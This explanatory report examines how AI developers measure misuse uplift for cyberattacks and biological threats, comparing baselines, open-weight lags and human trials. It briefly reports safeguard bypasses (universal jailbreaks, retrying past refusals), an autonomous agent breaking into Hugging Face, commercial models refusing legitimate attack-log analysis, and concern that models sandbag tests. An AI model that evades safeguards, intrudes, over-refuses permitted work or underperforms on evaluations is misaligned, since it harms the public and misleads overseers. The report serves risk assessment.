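Ready-made tools also limit what AI can add. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum members had little use for AI coding assistants because old scripts already did what they wanted. Skilled members gained more, mostly in routine programming such as checking for errors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests, however, that highly skilled attackers may get less immediate value from AI.

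Both could be right about different kinds of tool. An assistant that writes fragments of code is more useful to someone who can check and combine them. An agent that carries out a whole task would reduce that advantage and might help novices more. Hughes and colleagues' finding about novices may not last. They published it in March 2026, a month before two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that British government testers had seen.

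Sellers of criminal AI products sometimes overstate what they contain. Google found that Xanthorox, a service marketed as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Sophos' *AI in the underground* collected advertisements for many other AI-enabled tools but did not verify their claimed abilities. An assessor who counts both a service like Xanthorox and the commercial model behind it may be counting the same capability twice.

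### Specialised scientific tools

Specialised AI tools for biology can design proteins and do other work that general chatbots do less well. Using them no longer always requires programming. An interviewee for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) noted that a growing number of companies offer biological design services through web interfaces. These companies do not release the underlying models, so they can choose their customers and close accounts.

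NTI considers the gap between what AI can compute and what anyone can carry out in a physical laboratory a significant constraint. An expert with a laboratory can test ten designs and discard nine, while a novice may not recognise that all ten are bad. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separating demonstrated capabilities from speculative ones, and moving the line as systems improve. This would be a good rule for baselines too, because counting a tool that has only been announced could make the next model look harmless.

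### Earlier closed models

An attacker can get explanations, feedback and increasingly complete work from an earlier closed model, but its developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts or withdraw the model.

Published test scores often leave out these terms. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content off and reported that they outscored all its human experts on knowledge tests. Those scores are evidence of what the model can do, but the baseline should contain what an attacker can get from the public version.

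How much help an attacker can get from a model depends on its safeguards. The safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes professional services that give attackers anonymous premium access by registering accounts automatically and abusing free trials.

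People with legitimate purposes face the same restrictions. Commey recounts that after an autonomous AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face completed the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

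### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight model can supply much the same help as an older closed model, without the developer's supervision. The most careful estimate for cyberattacks is that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

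AISI matched each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, although they are closer to a real attack.

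Other estimates vary with the subject and the test. The table includes general and cyber indices from the research institute Epoch AI, the latter from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It also includes a comparison of 17 benchmarks from *How far behind are open models?* and a 2024 estimate quoted in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
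|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, quoting Epoch AI (2024) | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
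| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the longer lag on private benchmarks in the last two rows may be closer to the true lag than the figures in the other rows.

A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. A lag of a few months produced such a large gap because closed models had improved quickly that spring.

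Moonshot's next model made up much of that difference. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October release with Anthropic's June release and found them about level on three new ranges. AISI concluded that openly available models had become more capable, while the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Moonshot had cut hacking-related training data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model was still comparable to the best closed systems from June.

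The best closed models have improved again since June. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed it.

No equally careful estimate seems to exist for biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from its cyber results. According to The Next Web's summary, SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks together. An older OpenAI assessment found its open-weight gpt-oss model just 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on practical biology questions. Such small gaps are hard to interpret when AISI finds that leading models already outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, since two models near the top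 of a test may differ more than their scores suggest. But even the weaker model may know far more than a novice can put into practice.

### Downloading a model and using it

The lag in release dates shows when a capability becomes available in open form, but some actors will wait much longer to use it. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The larger gpt-oss model runs on one, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. "Open-weight models" in a baseline could therefore mean anything from a model that runs on a laptop to one that needs a small data centre.

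An attacker without the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent it, or pay a company that hosts the model. This removes most of the hardware barrier, but the company may keep records and can close the account, so the attacker loses some of the privacy that made an open-weight model attractive.

Running a model often costs little. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two both Chinese open-weight models. In a more demanding test, reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 per success. None of these figures includes the work of someone who can set the model up, give it a suitable task and recognise when it has gone wrong.

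Safeguards are a smaller obstacle. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber or biology tasks, and AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by trying again. But a novice has to know that such a model exists and why they might prefer it to the chatbot already on their phone. Lack of awareness is the easiest of these barriers to remove, since one online post can do it, so relying on it for long would be unwise.

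### What malicious actors actually use

Most recorded misuse of AI is more ordinary than the scenarios in safety frameworks. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that attackers most commonly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. It also reported, for the first time, that it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Some state-linked groups had begun using AI agents that carry out several steps on their own.

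Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which finds that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed models to plan attacks.

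The assessments disagree about whether AI tools have made cybercrime easier for criminals with few skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that the underground market for these tools matured in 2025 and lowered the barrier for such criminals, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant reduction in the skill needed to start. Google's conclusion rests partly on advertisements, which are better evidence of what people sell than of what buyers achieve. Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary cybercrime underground and left out states and serious organised crime, where the most capable users probably are.

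This evidence probably undercounts the use of open-weight models. Companies can observe misuse of their own services and researchers can read what criminals post, but neither is likely to detect someone who runs a downloaded model at home and tells nobody. The baseline should therefore include open-weight models even though few attackers have been caught using them, but it should not assume that every attacker already has the best one and uses it expertly. Evidence of actual use is most helpful for setting a realistic level of skill, and the assessor can then ask separately what a better-informed attacker could do.

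### When the baseline falls

Attackers can also lose resources that were part of the baseline. Software companies fix flaws that old criminal tools relied on, and AI companies close accounts. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic genetic material more strictly, which *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists among the measures against the misuse of AI in biology. But attackers can keep models they have downloaded, since no developer can recall every copy.

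The baseline can fall without increasing uplift. In the watch example, 10% of beginners succeed with the best existing model and 12% with the new one. Suppose suppliers of watch parts start turning amateurs away, and half the repairs that would have succeeded in each group now fail. The rates drop to 5% and 6%, so the uplift shrinks from two percentage points to one, although the ratio stays at 1.2.

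Now suppose that the new model is also good at suggesting repairs that need no new parts, so its users' success rate drops only to 10%. The uplift is then five points, enough to set off the developer's trigger, even though fewer beginners succeed with the new model than before the suppliers acted. The trigger should still fire, because the model undoes much of what the suppliers achieved. The developer would miss this if it kept using a control-group success rate measured before the suppliers changed their rules.

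## Baselines fixed at a past year

With a frozen baseline, a threshold that looks relative behaves like an absolute one. In the watch example, beginners succeed 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, and the developer adds safeguards if a model raises that rate by at least five percentage points. Because the 4% never changes, the developer could just as well promise to add safeguards once beginners with the model succeed at least 9% of the time. If s is the success rate with the new model, b the baseline rate and d the gain that triggers safeguards, then

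s − b ≥ d exactly when s ≥ b + d

The sum b + d stays constant with a frozen baseline but rises with a current-tools baseline as better models are released. The best existing model has already taken beginners to 10%, so a new model would have to raise that to 15% to set off the same trigger. If a developer released that model, the next one would have to raise it to 20%.

Uplift measured against a fixed year grows with every improvement in the models. Against a baseline of 4%, a model that takes beginners to 12% has an uplift of eight points, and one that takes them to 30% has an uplift of 26 points. Larger uplifts take fewer people to detect. The formula that gave about 300 people per group for telling 12% from 4% gives about 50 per group for telling 30% from 4%.

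A frozen baseline also makes the choice between differences and ratios matter less. If b is the same for every model, s − b and s / b both increase with s, so they rank models in the same order on any one task. The choice still matters when a developer compares different kinds of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the difference, because a 5% rise in heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attacks.

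### The argument for a fixed year

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one can hide growth in what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. If an attacker's other tools improve along with the models, each new model's advantage over them may stay level or shrink, even though people with the model can do far more than before. The Forum worries that this could mask increases in capability that call for a response from society as a whole. For instance, a health agency deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks needs to know the total increase in what novices can do, and has little use for the amount the latest release added.

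Fixing the baseline at a past year also settles whose models it includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a baseline might include the company's own existing systems or only its competitors' systems, and might even include systems competitors are expected to release. The choice matters because, if a company's own models count, each release raises the baseline for the next one. The company can then make a new model look less significant by releasing a weaker version first. A 2021 baseline excludes all of these systems, and the company cannot change it by releasing new ones.

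According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge whether a system meets predefined criteria within a stable baseline. Fixing the baseline for AI at a past year would at least make one company's results comparable over time. Results from different companies would be comparable only if the companies agreed on the year.

### 2021 compared with 2023

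The reference years in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are two years apart, but ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022. A 2021 baseline includes GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which became public that July. Neither could do much to help a novice through a failed experiment, so nearly everything a novice gains from a modern chatbot counts as uplift over 2021.

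Researchers have read the 2023 baseline in opposite ways. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives "2023-level technology" as its example of a baseline without modern AI. Williams and colleagues describe a past-date baseline as a comparison with the models available in 2023. The wording of Anthropic's 2025 policy fits either reading.

Whether the baseline includes the chatbots of 2023 could change a decision about safeguards. Suppose those chatbots took beginners in watch repair to 6%. With the same five-point trigger, the bar would be 11% if the chatbots counted and about 9% if they did not. A model that took beginners to 10% would therefore need safeguards only if the chatbots were excluded. Even the month chosen for the baseline could matter, because GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and Claude 2 and the open-weight Llama 2 in July.

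A 2023 baseline is easier to reconstruct because it is more recent. Anyone can still download Llama 2 and run it exactly as it was, but nobody can do that with a 2023 search engine. A 2023 baseline also suits an assessor who wants to know what later models have added to the chatbots of that year. But 2021 is the better year for tracking the whole contribution of chatbots, and it leaves much less to interpret. The choice of year probably makes little difference to whether the most capable models of late 2026 cross the threshold. It matters more for small models, which may be close to it.

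### Difficulties and replies

Researchers cannot give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Search engines now rank pages differently, some of the old pages have disappeared, and AI has written many of the new ones. Students who have used chatbots for four years also cannot set aside what they learnt from them for an experiment. Researchers could have tested a control group in 2021 and kept the results, but those results would not help with a task devised in 2026.

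Studies usually substitute today's web without AI tools. This probably makes the control group perform somewhat better than a real group from 2021 would have, so the study would understate uplift over 2021. But a developer rarely needs the exact 2021 success rate. If that rate was anywhere between 2% and 6%, the bar is between 7% and 11%, and a model that raises beginners' success rate to 30% crosses it either way. For a model near the bar, the developer can apply its policy of treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

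A harder problem is that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its own criticism of fixed baselines. Suppose cheap magnifying cameras have come onto the market, and beginners without any AI now succeed 8% of the time. The eight-point gain since 2021 then has two parts:

12% − 4% = (12% − 8%) + (8% − 4%)

The AI adds four points, which is below the trigger, but the trigger still fires because the cameras add another four. If the cameras alone had taken beginners to 9%, the trigger would fire even for a model that added nothing.

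A fixed baseline can also understate a model's effect. Suppose there are no such cameras, and suppliers of watch parts start turning amateurs away. Beginners now succeed 2% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with the new model. The model adds six points, but 8% is only four points above the 2021 rate, so the trigger is not met.

Someone who cares mainly about absolute risk might accept both results. On that view, a model that helps attackers a little is more worrying when everything else has become easier for them, and less worrying when good defences keep the success rate low. This view is reasonable, but it can't justify imposing safeguards on a model that adds nothing. A better remedy is to freeze only the AI part of the baseline and let the control group use today's cameras, suppliers and websites. California's definition of catastrophic risk does something similar for information.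 But more and more ordinary tools contain AI, so somebody has to decide what to remove from a search engine or a word processor.

Finally, a frozen baseline no longer distinguishes between releases once they have all passed the threshold. If one model passes by raising beginners' success rate to 9%, every later model that is at least as capable will pass too, and a model that raises it to 90% gets the same result. This is less of a defect than it seems, because the threshold exists to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and that decision should stay the same as long as models have the ability that made safeguards necessary. The threshold can also still separate large models from small ones. A developer can distinguish between models above the threshold by setting a higher one or by publishing the size of the uplift.

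Competition gives developers another reason to dislike a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. But a company can use different baselines at different stages. The Forum says Anthropic's 2025 policy used the fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before counting safeguards, and separately allowed the company to reconsider the required safeguards in light of what other developers were doing.

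A company could also change the baseline year openly, as statisticians do when they give a price index a new base year and publish figures that link the new series to the old one. An AI developer that moved from 2021 to 2026 could report uplift against both baselines for a while. Without that overlap, the change would hide five years of growth that the fixed year was meant to keep visible.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

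Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on 22 May 2025 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, which it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

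The policy that governed this decision included the 2023 baseline, but the baseline is hard to find in Anthropic's stated reasons, which emphasised the model's growing knowledge and ability. The nearest thing to a measured comparison with that baseline was a trial in which people with Opus 4 did about two and a half times as well as people with only internet access. The control group used the internet of 2025, so the trial only approximated the comparison the policy described.

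The fixed 2023 baseline may have mattered mostly because it excluded the argument that other models already offered attackers similar help. By May 2025, attackers could already use several capable chatbots from other companies and download DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Under a current-tools baseline, Anthropic would have had to assess only how much Opus 4 added to these tools, and it might well have been able to rule out a significant amount.

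The consequences of crossing a threshold can change even when its baseline is fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the release. Its one substantive change was that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to follow from a universal jailbreak than from theft. This argument is plausible, but how demanding a threshold is depends on what happens after it is crossed as well as on its baseline.

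OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent still needed the safeguards for High models at launch, because OpenAI does not deploy such models until it considers the risk sufficiently minimised.

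The 2021 baseline is hard to find in OpenAI's evidence too. Its tests mostly scored the model's own answers, sometimes against those of human experts. Such tests can show that a model knows things a novice does not, from which one can infer that it would help, but they don't measure how well the novice would have done with the tools of 2021. As in Anthropic's case, the baseline did prevent OpenAI from arguing that novices already had many other chatbots.

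Both companies acted before they had proof, and a fixed baseline makes such caution easier to justify. If the baseline is fixed and models keep improving, a model that falls just short of the threshold will soon have a successor that crosses it. A company that acts too early therefore applies safeguards roughly a few months before it needs them, and blocks some legitimate requests in the meantime. If the baseline moved, the company could not assume that its next model would cross the threshold, so it would have less reason to act early.

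### What happens after a crossing

OpenAI's later system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, mostly carry the biological rating forward. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI was "continuing to treat" the new model as High, as it had GPT-5.2, and applied the safeguards it had described for GPT-5. This is sensible, since repeating the argument about novices and 2021 for each release would waste effort. But readers can't learn from the rating alone how GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2.

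The November card for GPT-6.2 reports separate tests for High and Critical biological capability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards, notes that results got slightly worse on the High-level tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. Both GPT-6.2 models kept the High rating. Mowshowitz doubts that they deserve the Critical rating but is not confident, partly out of concern that the models may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

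The 2021 baseline no longer helps distinguish between leading models, because their High rating is settled and the remaining question is whether they are Critical, a threshold with no baseline year. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The first condition depends on what the expert could have done without the model, but OpenAI does not specify which tools the expert would have. The second needs no baseline because it describes what the model does by itself.

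Some newer tests have no obvious connection to a novice in 2021 either. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Turner describes an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics. Most novices could not have made useful predictions with any year's tools, so comparing the model with the academics would be more informative.

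Outside testers have filled part of the gap by comparing new models with older ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct step up. Its most consequential finding was that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The model would have been rated High both before and after the correction, although the difference between the two variants could matter a great deal if the filters failed.

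Anthropic has moved further away from making a fresh threshold decision for each model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' systems. This preserves much of the benefit of a frozen baseline, provided that Anthropic can estimate absolute risk well enough. Developers started comparing against baselines because absolute risk is hard to estimate.

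Between these reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It therefore decides whether a new analysis is needed by comparing the model with recent ones, but the weapons thresholds do not change.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on such judgments, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is also a fixed baseline, but it is a single model that Anthropic can run again for comparison.

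## What the control group is allowed to use

A framework can refer to "existing resources" without listing them, but researchers who test its uplift threshold on people have to turn that baseline into rules for a control group. They have to decide whether participants may watch YouTube, ask a question on a forum or read the AI-written answer above the search results. These rules define the trial's baseline, so its result applies only to people who have the same resources.

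The wording of Amazon's weapons threshold leaves open whether "publicly available tools" include downloadable AI models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used almost the same definition in a trial for Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They gave the control group a traditional search engine and no model, so in practice they treated "publicly available tools" as excluding AI. An assessor who thinks downloadable models count could accept all the results and still maintain that the trial had not tested the threshold.

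Amazon's wording is fairly common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI help.

None of the five trials in the table below let the control group use AI. Their results are therefore relevant to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, and to Anthropic's 2023 baseline if one reads it as excluding that year's chatbots. They do not show how much a model adds beyond the open-weight models that Microsoft counts as already available.

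### The main trials

The oldest of the five, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and lab experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

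GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, but OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND, an American research institute, had also found no significant difference in a 15-team trial of models available in summer 2023.

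Anthropic got a much larger result in the Claude Opus 4 trial that contributed to its ASL-3 decision in 2025. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model did 2.53 times as well as those with only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, criticize earlier trials of this kind for having as few as 8 to 10 participants and testing one model at a time. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, and let those working with AI choose among several models. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each under one of these two conditions.

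Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This seems to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), because they label the interval as an odds ratio and report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to 18%, whereas multiplying accuracy itself by 4.16 would raise it to 21%. Novices with AI were therefore probably closer to three and a half times as accurate, in the ordinary sense.

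Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The largest laboratory trial produced a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers, mostly from the organisation Active Site, used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate from one another. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

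| Trial | Participants | Task | Control group | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers, up to five hours | Internet without generative AI | GPT-4 | +0.88 points out of ten for biologists, +0.25 for students; not significant |
| Anthropic (2025) | A small group | Written plan | Internet | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times the control result |
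| Hong and colleagues (trial in 2025) | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet without AI; no messaging or posting | Leading models from three companies | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks, up to 13 hours | Internet without AI | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |
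| Gupta and colleagues (2026) | Non-experts, mostly with some relevant coursework | Written plans for four types of weapon | Traditional search engine | A model before release | Material uplift confirmed only for radiological weapons |

### Why the results differ

The widest gap is between the trials of Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues. The baseline cannot explain much of it, because both control groups had the ordinary internet and no AI. The models cannot explain much either, because o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were available in both trials. The main remaining explanations are the tasks and the small number of successes in the laboratory.

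On a computer-based task, a model can sometimes supply the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. A novice can't complete laboratory work by copying, because even with perfect instructions they have to keep a sample sterile and judge by eye whether cells look healthy.

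In Hong and colleagues' study, the control group could use YouTube, which people in both groups named as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the researchers had limited the control group to text, it would probably have done worse, and the same models would have looked more useful.

Biologists disagree about how much of a barrier such practical skill is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, but that the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The control group's results give some support to the first part of that claim. With no AI and no teacher, 55% of its members learned to keep human cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 69% of the group with AI.

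OpenAI's trial differs from the later ones in several ways. GPT-4 was a weaker model and could not browse the web, and half of the participants were expert biologists, who need less help. The biologists still gained more than the students, perhaps because they could make better use of the answers. But they also had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students with the public version spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

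Sample size matters most for the laboratory result. Two more successes in the group with AI would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

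The computer-based trial has the opposite weakness. It collected many answers, but ten people supplied most of those to the question sets. Some of the trial's participants had also tested language models before. The trial therefore provides good evidence about its participants but weaker evidence about novices in general.

So the trials' results differ less than they appear to from the headline figures. Anthropic's 2.53 lies inside the laboratory trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Even if AI really did make novices two and a half times as likely to finish, the laboratory trial could, with some bad luck, have produced the same four and five successes.

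Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people with AI succeeded than people without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because a person who fails early is also missing from every later step. Still, it suggests that AI helped people to get started and make progress, even if it didn't help them to finish.

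Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect a safety trial should be able to detect. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a twofold uplift, which could count as "significant" under a framework that gives no number.

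Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual level and want lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. The stricter level requires about 50% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. It seems a poor choice for a threshold that requires the developer to show that a model is safe, because it makes "no significant uplift" easier to report.

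### When the control group already has the key document

One task in the computer-based trial best illustrates how the control group's resources can change a result. On this long virology problem, people without AI averaged 0.582 and people with AI averaged 0.534, a difference that was not significant. On a separate set of virology questions, the scores were 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it.

Zhang and colleagues gave everyone who attempted the long problem the published paper it was based on. They suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants only had to understand the right source, not find it. If so, AI helped in the other tasks partly by finding sources. A framework would class the paper as "publicly available" whether or not participants were given it, but novices in the other tasks had to find their own sources.

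This is not a clean experiment, because the long problem differed from the other tasks in more ways than the paper. Only about 15 people attempted that problem, the models did not have the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. A better test would give the same task to two control groups, one with the key document and one without.

The baseline also includes the resources that both groups receive, which are easy to overlook. In the laboratory trial, everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory of materials, unlimited attempts and 39 four-hour sessions. A novice working alone would find a laboratory much harder to get than internet access. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up, so it could not detect any help a model gives with those tasks. Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed up to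 a year, which is more time than participants had.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory trial

After the laboratory trial, some people concluded that a lack of practical skill holds novices back however good their advice is. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough. To investigate, SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, as reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

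The researchers looked closely at DNA assembly. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and the right method for joining them. These choices can be made entirely on a computer, so this should have been one of the parts of the trial where AI helped most.

Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded.

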